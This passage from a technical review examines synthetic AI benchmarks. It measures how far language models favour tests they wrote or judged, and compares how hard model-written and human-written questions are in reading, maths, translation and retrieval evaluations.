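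Most of the improvement came from simply mixing the tests. In mathematics, with the main writing method, the results were as follows.

| | Self-bias | Correlation with human test |
|---|---|---|
| One question writer, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Steps 1 to 3, tests combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All four steps | 0.014 | 0.939 |

With equal weights, self-bias was 0.031 with three models writing questions and 0.008 with seven, when each model had written only a seventh of the test. The review of reference answers helped much less, raising the share that o3-mini judged correct from 87.7 to 89.2 percent, perhaps because the model that made a mistake also decided whether to correct it. The full procedure uses about 30 percent more tokens, but a benchmark builder could get most of the benefit by pooling questions from several models.

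### Three models write, translate and judge

A program can mark multiple-choice tests, but translations need a judge, which gives a model another chance to favour itself. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations from 1 to 6. The team chose languages with relatively little training data because all three models translate major languages almost perfectly.

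They turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and defined self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. A negative number means that the model ranked better on its own benchmark. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own benchmark, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. The average of the last two is 1.67, so Claude's self-bias was −0.55. Each of the three models came first on its own benchmark.

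Xu and colleagues also tested writing and judging separately. To test writing, they kept the synthetic texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a program built for that purpose. To test judging, they had the models score translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, an existing collection.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
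| Judges the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Their evidence is that every model favoured itself significantly more when it both wrote the texts and judged than when it only wrote the texts. This shows that judging adds to the bias, but it doesn't show that writing adds to a judge's bias. Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves more when they only judged than when they did both. The comparison is loose, as Xu and colleagues point out, because the judging experiment used different texts. Still, only Claude's results fit the claim that doing both produces more bias than doing either alone.

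Each model's self-bias figure also depends on its rivals under this definition. If Claude ranks itself too high, it pushes Gemini down on Claude's benchmark, and Gemini's better rank on its own benchmark then looks like stronger self-bias. The experiment used the other models' rankings in place of human ratings, so it can show that the models disagree in their own favour, but not how far each is from the truth.

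### How strongly judges prefer their own work

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' outputs. This is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) makes this point about earlier work in which a model compared its own text with another model's. To rule out a real difference in quality, researchers need an outside opinion of the same answers.

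Studies in which AI judges rate models from their own family have reached different results. *Re-Search* (2026), which tests models on a questioning game about research ideas, used three judges. Each rated models of its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. This bias was too small to affect the ranking, which stayed the same when the same-family judge was left out. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, even ranked its own family last.

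*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also used human ratings. It compared three models' answers to the same questions, subtracting the human ratings of each answer and then the average rating from judges of other families. The remaining differences were at most 0.035 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found no detectable preference among models for their own text, but acknowledges that its data could not rule out the same-family effects of 3 to 12 points measured in other studies. It also cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If that is right, some of the apparent preference for text from a judge's own family is a preference for predictable wording.

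Self-preference therefore varies with the judges and the task. The large effects in the translation experiment may not carry over to other settings, because they came from languages in which the models write poorly, and poor writing might make a model's own habits easier to spot.

### Repetitive texts and the diversity filter

Xu and colleagues considered two reasons why writing the test might help a model. The first is that a model asked for a text and a reference translation together may avoid anything it can't translate. When they asked for both, translations of Gemini's Bemba texts had a MetricX error score of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when they asked for texts alone. The changes for GPT-4.1 (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89) were much smaller. The same avoidance could occur whenever a model writes a question and its reference answer in one step, as most models that write questions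 do.

But an easier text can help every model, and a benefit they all share doesn't change their ranking. When the models wrote texts without translations, the self-bias remained. For Bemba, with each model also acting as judge, it changed from −0.59 to −0.52 for Gemini, from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.

The second explanation is that the texts are repetitive. The instructions specified different topics, lengths and styles, but in Bemba and Aymara each model reused the same words and phrases. On a measure of shared character sequences, GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 when compared with its own texts on other topics, 32.3 with Gemini's and 31.6 with Claude's. Xu and colleagues argue that a model translates its own habitual phrases better than other models do, and may also recognise those phrases and score them higher when it acts as the judge.

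In extreme cases the text broke down into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. Gemini's translation left out the repetition and read as normal English, ending with a remark that phones are also useful for "various other activities". At least ten repeated four-word sequences appeared in 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts and 5.8 percent of GPT-4.1's, but in none of Claude's.

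But the evidence that Gemini handles such texts better than its rivals is weak. Of the 89 repetitive texts Gemini wrote, Gemini translated 12 cleanly, GPT-4.1 eight and Claude five, judging by the published percentages. GPT-4.1 had no consistent advantage on its own 23 repetitive texts, and in Aymara it translated fewer of them cleanly than either rival. It also showed more writing bias than Gemini despite writing far fewer repetitive texts, so severe repetition can be only part of the explanation.

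Similarity in general has better support, because Xu and colleagues varied it and measured the effect. For each of a model's 200 texts, they averaged the similarity to the five closest of that model's other texts. They then formed three sets of 50: the most similar texts, the least similar texts and a random selection. The diversity filter they recommend selects the least similar set.

| Texts | Gemini, writing only | GPT-4.1, writing only | Claude, writing only | Gemini, both jobs | GPT-4.1, both jobs | Claude, both jobs |
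|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Xu and colleagues compare the top and bottom rows, which is a fair test of whether similarity matters. The difference was significant for all three models when an independent program did the scoring. For a builder deciding whether to use the filter, the random row is a better comparison than the bottom row, because it shows the results without the filter. Using a different judge would help more than the filter. When the same model was writer and judge, the filter helped Gemini somewhat, hardly helped Claude and did not help GPT-4.1, and it required four times as many texts.

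### Does self-bias disappear in English?

If the texts are repetitive because the models have limited command of the language, self-bias should be weaker in languages they know well. The translation results fit this prediction. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, their self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero, compared with −0.16 to −0.62 when they wrote in those languages. The variety of words was also similar across the three models' English texts, but differed sharply across their texts in the other languages.

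To test whether this holds beyond translation, Xu and colleagues had the same models write open-ended prompts like those people enter on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The models then answered the prompts and judged the answers. Xu and colleagues describe the self-bias in English and Korean as near zero.

| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
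|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

That description fits Gemini and Claude but not GPT-4.1, whose figures in English and Korean are almost the same as in Bemba. Part of its English figure seems to come from something other than self-bias, because all three models received better ranks on GPT-4.1's English benchmark than on the other two, Gemini by 0.122 and Claude by 0.107. All three can improve at once because tied answers apparently share the better rank, so a judge that awards many ties raises every model's average. If we subtract the other two models' average improvement, GPT-4.1's own advantage is about 0.09 in English and 0.14 in both Korean and Bemba. By this rough correction, its self-bias is smaller in English than in Bemba, but no smaller in Korean. The chatbot figures were published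 without significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Low self-bias can also mean that a test is too easy to reveal any. In a trial with Chinese texts, Gemini as judge gave its own English translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and the other two models' 5.998. Each judge still scored its own translations highest, by tiny margins. A benchmark on which almost every model gets full marks also can't help a builder choose between them.

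Writing a test in English or French, as with the legal benchmark written by GPT-4, therefore removes only one possible source of self-bias. Models that write fluent and varied French should leave fewer of the patterns that Xu and colleagues found in Bemba, though they did not test French. Wrong reference answers are a separate problem, and the seven models in the first experiment wrote many of them in English. A model that misreads an exception in a statute when writing the reference answer may misread it again when taking the test, whatever the language. To rule out self-bias in an English or French legal test, a builder still has to check the reference answers and use a judge from another model family.

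### What happened with newer models

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a repetition with newer models. Six models wrote questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts, and ten models answered them. *BenchBench* describes the overall advantage for a model's own family as typically modest. For the English computer science test, it adds Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast and reports figures for eight families.

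| Family of the answering model | Accuracy on its own family's questions | Accuracy on other families' questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 93.6% | 91.0% | +2.6 |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 87.0% | +1.8 |
| Doubao | 88.8% | 87.3% | +1.5 |
| Llama | 83.3% | 82.3% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 91.5% | 90.8% | +0.7 |
| Grok | 92.7% | 92.6% | +0.2 |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 89.5% | −3.1 |
| Claude | 79.0% | 88.1% | −9.1 |

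Zheng and colleagues warn that these differences don't account for difficulty, so a family that writes hard questions will seem biased against itself. Qwen and Claude wrote the two hardest sets. On the questions a program could mark, the models averaged 84.6 percent on Qwen's set, 85.7 percent on Claude's, and about 89 percent on the others. Adjusting for difficulty turns Qwen's deficit into an advantage of about one point. Difficulty explains only about three points of Claude's nine-point deficit, so Claude's questions were harder for Claude than for other models.

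The smaller effects make sense if wrong reference answers are the main cause of self-bias, because Zheng and colleagues removed many of those answers. They left out questions that a judge had flagged for incorrect answers or ambiguous wording. Two people later checked 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in only five.

In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) removed this cause entirely. Their test asks whether a software version satisfies a rule such as "at least 2.0 but below 3.0". Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 questions, but Chen and Liu discarded the models' answers and kept only questions on which two independent programs agreed. Five of the six models tested scored 3 to 10 points higher on their own family's questions than on the other two families' questions, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Pro,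 scored significantly lower on its own questions (70.0 percent) than on the others (83.9 percent). Both patterns could arise if Gemini's questions were harder, since that would lower Gemini's score on its own questions and the other models' scores on questions from outside their families. Sixty questions per family were also too few to detect a modest self-bias.

Averages can hide large gaps in individual models' scores. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that required them to use outside software tools. Several model families had written the tasks, and a program checked whether each answering model had produced the required effects. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family. But GLM-5.1, which ranked second overall, solved 71.9 percent of its own family's tasks and 46.4 percent of the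 rest. GPT-5.4 mini had a similar gap of 28 points. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1 fell to third place and the rest of the ranking barely changed.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, that models had almost no advantage on puzzles written by their own family. Models from four families wrote the puzzles, which asked the answering model to find something wrong in a text. No family came first on its own test.

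### Keeping the question writer out of the comparison

The simplest precaution is to leave out a model's own questions when scoring it. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 19 models, each of which wrote 30 mathematics problems and solved only those written by the others. Because each model took a slightly different test, a statistical model estimated every solver's ability and every problem's difficulty together to make the results comparable. If any solver disagreed with the answer given by the model that wrote the problem, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem was sound and chose the correct answer from those submitted.

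This rule stops models from benefiting from mistakes in the questions they wrote, but it gave GPT-5.4, which was also being tested, a new way to influence the results. The team therefore repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5 percent of cases, and chose the same answer for 99.4 percent of the problems both kept.

Benchmark builders can also give the question writer less freedom. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand movement in videos, used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write questions and to answer them. But Gemini only filled in fixed question templates, and the correct and incorrect options came from human annotations. This protects the answer key and limits the effects of style, but the questions can only cover what the template's author thought of.

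Selecting questions can introduce the opposite bias. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, kept items that a panel of five models had got wrong, which put those models and their relatives at a disadvantage. When *M-GATE* rescored each family on items chosen without using that family's models, those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI did noticeably better. If a benchmark is made harder by discarding the questions that the model writing them can answer, that model may therefore look worse than it is.

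The question writer can also be a model that isn't being tested. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each benchmark three weaker open models in Bemba. All three put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. Their average ranks were close, except that GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3 about a quarter of a rank lower than the other two did. Xu and colleagues attribute the agreement to the large gap in quality between the question writers and the models tested. The open models also differed clearly from one another, which makes agreement easier. A builder choosing among small models to run on her own computers can reasonably use a much stronger model to write the test, but this result doesn't support doing so when the stronger model is itself one of the options.

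## Two human reading tests rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo: the effect on difficulty

Self-bias helps one model at the expense of others, but a synthetic benchmark can also be easier or harder for every model than a test written by people. This matters to a builder deciding whether a system is good enough to release. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write new questions for two existing reading tests, and most of the five models they tested did better on the new questions. But two other projects, YourBench and CHASE, used language models to produce hard questions.

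### What the two reading tests ask

Both tests give the answering model a Wikipedia passage and a question about it. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. Its question writers had to ask about something a negated statement implies, rather than a fact the passage states. One passage describes Sigma Octantis, the south pole star, which lies more than one degree from the pole and is "barely visible on a clear night". The human question asks whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it on a cloudless night to find their direction to within one degree. The reader has to infer that they could not. Most answers in CondaQA are "yes", "no" or "don't know".

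Each CondaQA passage also comes in three altered versions. One rewords the negated statement, one changes what it negates, and one removes the negation. For example, in one passage a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and in an altered version the guitar is destroyed too. The answer to "Was he able to use his guitar after the fire?" changes from yes to no. A model that relies on a shortcut will often get one version right and another wrong, so researchers also measure consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the passage.

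DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting, adding and comparing. One passage describes an American football game between the Lions and the Rams, and the human-written question is how many more yards the last touchdown was than the first. The model has to find both touchdowns (five yards and one yard) and subtract. DROP uses token F1, which measures how much the words in the reply overlap with those in the reference answer. When the answer is a number, the reply is marked either right or wrong.

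### How GPT-4 Turbo wrote its versions

Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the original tests and first prompted it with the instructions given to the human writers, which worked poorly. One researcher checked the questions against the original guidelines in batches of 16. At most four of the first CondaQA questions passed, and ten of the first DROP questions did.

The team then wrote new prompts that split the job into steps. For CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo had to identify what the passage negated, undo the negation, consider what followed from it and then write a question. It wrote eight questions for each passage. Further calls to a language model checked them against the guidelines, and the first question to pass every check went into the test. The CondaQA checks removed, among others, questions that restated the negation. The DROP checks removed questions that were too simple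 or needed outside knowledge.

By the end of this process, 81.2 percent of the 16 CondaQA questions and all 16 DROP questions were valid. In samples of more than 100 questions each, the figures were 72.8 percent for CondaQA and 88.7 percent for DROP, so the 16-question samples used to tune the prompts had overstated the valid share. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning to the prompt raised the valid share from 43.8 to 75 percent for DROP but cut it from 81.2 to 37.5 percent for CondaQA.

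Before testing any models, the researchers discarded the invalid questions and paid three people to answer each of the others. They kept a question only if at least two of the three agreed, and used the agreed answer as the reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, but the reference answers came from people, which removes the problem of wrong reference answers, the main source of self-bias in the experiment with seven models.

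### Researchers liked the synthetic questions

Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students to compare synthetic and human questions about the same passage and choose the one that better met the guidelines. For CondaQA, the participants preferred the synthetic question in 35.5 percent of pairs and the human one in 32.3 percent. For DROP, the figures were 25.0 and 18.8 percent, and most of the other pairs were ties. The two tests had only 63 pairs in total, so the synthetic questions led by one pair for CondaQA and two for DROP.

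The synthetic questions' lead grows to 53.3 against 20.0 percent for CondaQA, and 31.8 against 4.5 percent for DROP, when the comparison includes only pairs whose synthetic question both the annotator and an author judged valid. This favors the synthetic questions, because it removes the bad ones but keeps the bad human ones. When the task was to add a reasoning step to an existing DROP question, however, the researchers preferred the human version in 34.4 percent of pairs and the synthetic one in 18.8 percent. It is fairer to say that they saw little difference in quality.

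*CHIMERA* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Two AI judges, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked mathematics and physics problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written problems from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a very demanding test. The judges come from the same two companies as the models that wrote the problems, so their ranking is weaker evidence than the opinion of independent people. In any case, a question can follow the guidelines perfectly and still be easy.

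### How much easier the questions were

All five models scored much higher on the synthetic DROP questions. The table gives token F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Newer models have since replaced all five.

| Answering model | Human DROP questions | Synthetic DROP questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (question writer) | 59.3 | 81.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 23.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
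| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 17.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.5 points higher on the questions it had written itself, but the other four models gained 20.4 points on average, and two of them gained more than GPT-4 Turbo. On the self-bias measure from the seven-model experiment, GPT-4 Turbo scores about 0.03 and Llama scores 0.08, although Llama wrote none of the questions. Nearly all of the drop in difficulty is therefore separate from self-bias. The five models also rank in the same order on both versions, so a builder who only wanted to choose among them would have made the same choice using the synthetic version.

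The size of the gain is less certain, because the human sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, and the synthetic questions were only 1.7 points easier than those. Gill and colleagues disclose this and checked that it was not a fault in their software. Other researchers had earlier picked out these human questions to make a harder variant of DROP. Since the synthetic questions used the same passages, difficult passages can't explain the gap, but the choice of questions might. For GPT-4o, the effect of synthetic writing could be from about 2 to 23 points.

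CondaQA doesn't have this problem, because o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the human sample as on the full set the sample came from. In Gill and colleagues' main run of this test, a model answered a question about all versions of a passage in one conversation. In their other run, each version had its own conversation. The table shows percent accuracy on the original passages.

| Answering model | Human, one conversation | Synthetic, one conversation | Human, separate conversations | Synthetic, separate conversations |
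|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (question writer) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 66.1 | 83.1 |

The other models gained between 3 and 17 points on the synthetic questions, but Llama's accuracy hardly changed in either run. In the main run, its consistency across all four versions of a passage fell from 51.2 percent on the human set to 36.4 percent on the synthetic one. In separate conversations the two figures were almost equal (27.9 and 27.3 percent), so the fall may have more to do with how Llama handles a long conversation than with who wrote the questions.

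The models' ranking changed too. In the main run, GPT-4o came last on the human questions and first on the synthetic ones, while Llama dropped from first to third. Six of the ten pairs of models switched order between the two versions, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.2. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The synthetic test had 59 questions, so each is worth 1.7 points, and a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about ten points. With separate conversations, Qwen moved from last place to first, but all five models were within two questions of one another on the synthetic test. When scores are that close, the order of the models is more or less arbitrary. The narrow spread is still a drawback of easy questions, since the human version had about as many questions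 and spread the same models over 17 points.

### Why the synthetic questions were easier

Gill and colleagues suspect that the prompts and filters that made the questions valid also made them easy, though they didn't test this. Their explanation is plausible because a question survives only if a language model can confirm that it follows the rules, and a subtle or unusual question is more likely to fail that check. Requiring two of three people to agree on the answer also tends to remove hard questions, because people disagree about them more often. The human questions did not have to pass these new checks.

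Synthetic CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human ones, whose extra words often added conditions. GPT-4 Turbo's question about Sigma Octantis was whether the star would be reliable under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. To answer it, a reader needs to know only that the star is dim, whereas the human question also involves its distance from the pole and the sailors' inexperience. For the Lions game, GPT-4 Turbo's question was how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. The passage describes the last one as "his second of the game", so the reader doesn't have to count them.

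Not every pair fits this pattern. For another football passage, answering the human question requires finding the longest field goal of the game, while answering GPT-4 Turbo's requires finding how much longer a kicker's second field goal was than his first, which takes an additional step.

People may also have produced more varied questions. According to Gill and colleagues, the original writers interpreted the guidelines in different ways and sometimes added "extra flair". One model following one prompt seems less likely to do this, but the study did not measure variety.

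Another difference in DROP is that the human writers had to write questions that BiDAF, a reading model from 2017, could not answer. GPT-4 Turbo did not have to meet this requirement, so it may account for part of the human questions' difficulty. A benchmark builder could give the question writer the same requirement, but Gill and colleagues deliberately avoided it because questions written so that a particular model can't answer them can be unnatural.

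### YourBench: new questions in the style of MMLU

Shashidhar and colleagues got the opposite result when they used YourBench to recreate seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. The eight models they tested had lower average scores on the new questions than on the originals, though their ranking stayed the same.

Shashidhar and colleagues describe the new questions as consistently harder, which overstates the result. Most of the drop in scores came from social science and world religions. In virology and anatomy, seven of the eight models scored higher on the new questions than on the old ones. The unchanged ranking was also partly luck, because the models in second, third and fourth place were within 0.6 points of one another.

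Other work suggests that rankings on AI-written test material often roughly match those on human-written material. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) recreated part of MMLU-Pro from textbooks, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write the questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) tested programs that sort and search library documents on 62,899 texts written by language models. The programs' ranking carried over to human-written books and real catalogue records more reliably than their scores did. He warns that the synthetic scores do not estimate accuracy on a real library's catalogue.

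Contamination may partly explain the lower scores on the MMLU copies, since MMLU has been public since 2020 and the copies were new. Bommarito cites a similar case in which researchers built a new test to match an existing mathematics test, and some models' accuracy was up to eight points lower on the new one. A drop of that kind shows that the old scores were too high and is not evidence that the new questions are harder.

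Contamination can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo's questions were easier. CondaQA and DROP are public, so any answers the models had memorised would have raised their scores on the human versions and narrowed the gap.

### CHASE: building a hard problem in easy steps

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) present CHASE, a method designed to produce difficult synthetic questions, in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*. CHASE starts from a simple problem with a known answer and makes it harder one step at a time. They argue that if a model instead writes a complex problem and then solves it to get the reference answer, the problem is one the model can already solve.

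For mathematics, the program starts with a school-level word problem from an existing test. Suppose its answer is that Jack has four pens. The question writer, GPT-4o mini, adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now, and asks how many Jill has. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, solve the new step, and if either disagrees with the answer of 12, the program discards the step and tries again. The next step might build on Jill's 12 pens in the same way. The finished problem has two to eight steps and leaves out the intermediate answers, so the answering model has to work through all the steps, while the checkers only had to solve one at a time.

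CHASE hides the answer in a different way for questions about documents. GPT-4o invents a user, such as a graduate student in New York who wants to know how to refuse a rent increase, and writes an answer with several points. It then writes long documents that scatter those points among irrelevant material, including answers to similar questions, such as how to raise the rent on a flat the student is subletting. GPT-4o mini checks that the documents contain every point of the answer and that none of the irrelevant material belongs in the answer. In a third set of problems, models must write a function that uses other functions hidden in a large collection of code, and a program tests whether it works.

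The best of 15 models scored 63.2 percent on the document questions, 38.2 percent on code and 65.4 percent on mathematics. Two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, scored 32.2 and 39.4 percent on the CHASE mathematics questions, compared with around 85 to 90 percent on the older tests that supplied the starting problems.

Part of this difficulty came from selection. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini attempt the finished problems and removed many of those it solved. They cut the document set from 1,000 questions to 671 by removing half of the questions it had answered correctly twice. It must therefore have answered about 66 percent correctly both times, but it scored 50.2 percent on the final set. In mathematics, they cut about 1,500 problems to 500 by removing roughly three-quarters of those it had solved, so it must have originally solved 80 to 90 percent, compared with 48.4 percent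 on the final set.

Building the problems step by step also made them harder than a simple request did, so selection isn't the whole explanation. Patel and colleagues asked models directly for challenging questions and discarded the same proportion of solved ones. GPT-4o scored 78 percent on the resulting document questions and 88.9 percent on the mathematics, compared with 55.3 and 59.8 percent on the CHASE versions. The direct method was also unreliable, since 34 of 100 mathematics problems had unclear wording or a wrong solution. CHASE had no matching set of human questions, so we can't tell whether people given the same task would have written harder ones.

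The two projects differ mainly in how they filtered questions. Gill and colleagues kept questions that models and people judged clear, while Patel and colleagues kept more of those that a model got wrong. The CHASE document questions also involve longer texts, with more than 6,000 tokens compared with a few paragraphs for a DROP passage, and the models tested did worse as the amount of irrelevant text grew.

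### Telling hard questions from faulty ones

Scores also fall when questions are unclear or the reference answers are wrong. About 15 percent of the YourBench questions that people checked were defective. Those questions came from other documents, not from the MMLU copies. If the copies had the same defect rate and models could only guess among four options on the defective questions, a model that answered 80 percent of the sound questions correctly would score 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 25, or about 72 percent. That is a loss of eight points even if the questions were no harder. The real loss is probably smaller, because models can still answer some defective questions.

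Discarding the questions that a model solves raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 75 of 1,500 problems, or 5 percent, have a wrong reference answer. If the model used for selection never gives the same wrong answer, it is marked wrong on all 75, so they all stay in the pool. Once the pool has shrunk to 500, they make up 15 percent of it. CHASE's step-by-step checks should reduce the initial number of errors, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers, and that some use unnatural language.

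Tests written by people also have faults. One DROP question is "How many yards did Rivers complete?" The passage mentions only the quarterback's touchdown passes, so it is unclear whether the writer wanted the total for those passes or for the whole game. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked MMLU's questions for unclear wording and wrong answers, and tested whether language models could find the errors. In college mathematics, none of the four models tested exceeded an F1 of about 32 percent with any prompt, so a builder can't count on an automatic filter to catch everything.

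Having people answer the questions is the most direct way to find out whether a low score reflects real difficulty. People scored 91.9 percent on CondaQA and 96.4 percent on DROP, so faulty questions can account for only a small part of the models' errors on those tests as a whole. The same check on a synthetic test would show how much of its difficulty comes from defects, but collecting human answers costs money; Gill and colleagues spent $1,744 on 1,242 of them.

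Even a sound and difficult question may have little to do with what users need. An eight-step problem about pens is hard because it is long, while the rent question is hard because the relevant rules are spread over several documents, a difficulty a tenant might well run into. Human questions also differ in what makes them hard. Those in CondaQA were longer than the synthetic ones, whereas the students' questions to the Warsaw chatbot were hard partly because they were so short. If a builder discarded easy synthetic questions until her system's average matched its score on users' questions, the two tests could still be hard for different reasons, and improving the system's score on one might not improve its score on the other.

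## Workplace assistants tested on users' questions and on synthetic ones

The human questions in CondaQA and DROP came from people writing a test. Van Elburg and colleagues instead used questions that users had asked two working assistants at the software company Pegasystems. They tested whether 100 questions written by GPT-4o would produce the same ranking of a group of RAG systems as the users' questions. The rankings mostly agreed when only the retriever's settings changed, but often disagreed when the answering model changed.

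### How the users' questions became a benchmark

One assistant uses the documentation of Launchpad, a Pegasystems product, to answer questions, and the other uses the company's sales documents. An expert reviewed the real queries in the Launchpad assistant's records and kept only those that seemed relevant and sensible. The expert then marked and edited the assistant's answers, and the edited versions served as reference answers. The sales questions also came from users' conversations, again with edited answers.

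The resulting benchmark is cleaner than raw user queries, and all its questions are answerable. The reference answers are partly machine-written, since they started as an assistant's replies. Van Elburg and colleagues don't say which model wrote those replies, but a model with a similar style could have an advantage on the "human" benchmark too.

They added two public collections based on Wikipedia. In SQuAD, crowd workers wrote questions whose answers are short extracts from the text. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions with long answers that cover the possible meanings.

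| Collection | Documents | Human questions | Documents used for the 100 synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 475 | 100 | 20 |
| ASQA | 166 | 100 | 20 |
| Launchpad | 378 | 94 | 50 |
| Sales | 29,987 | 99 | 20 |

Van Elburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o one document at a time and asked it to write questions that could be answered from that document. They used no automatic filtering because they wanted to see how well the simplest method works.

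### When only the retriever changed

In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini answered all the questions and only the retriever's settings varied. The four systems retrieved at most one chunk, at most five, at most ten, or the top ten regardless of how poorly they matched the question. Van Elburg and colleagues ranked the systems on each measure and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings from human and synthetic questions.

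Tau averaged 0.84 across the four collections on BLEU, which counts word sequences that a reply shares with the reference answer. It averaged 0.67 on both ROUGE, which is also based on shared words, and similarity of meaning. At that value, about one pair in six was reversed.

Context precision uses a judge to check whether the retriever puts useful chunks at the top of its list. On this measure, tau averaged only 0.08, close to what random orders would give. All four systems scored well on the synthetic questions because the first chunk was usually enough to answer them. On most of the human benchmarks, the system limited to one chunk did clearly worse. A builder who relied on the synthetic scores might retrieve only one chunk to save money, which would give users worse answers.

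The agreement on the other measures is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the four systems differ mainly in how much text they pass to the answering model, and more text generally gave better results on both kinds of benchmark. Choosing between search methods is harder. The Warsaw chatbot's hybrid retriever led on synthetic questions but lost that lead on students' questions, and a Danish study found a similar reversal.

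In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied an assistant for Denmark's national encyclopedia. They compared 1,000 queries from its search logs with questions GPT-5.2 wrote from its articles. One method they tested, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for text that resembles it. Another method, the cascade, starts with an ordinary hybrid search and calls a language model only if that search finds nothing.

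On real queries, the cascade scored 0.14 points higher than HyDE on a five-point scale and took about a third less time. On GPT-5.2's unedited questions, HyDE scored 0.05 points higher. Hussain and Nielbo also had GPT-3.5 Turbo shorten the questions to keywords to make them more like real queries, but HyDE's lead grew to 0.14 points. The shortened questions still used a richer vocabulary than real users did.

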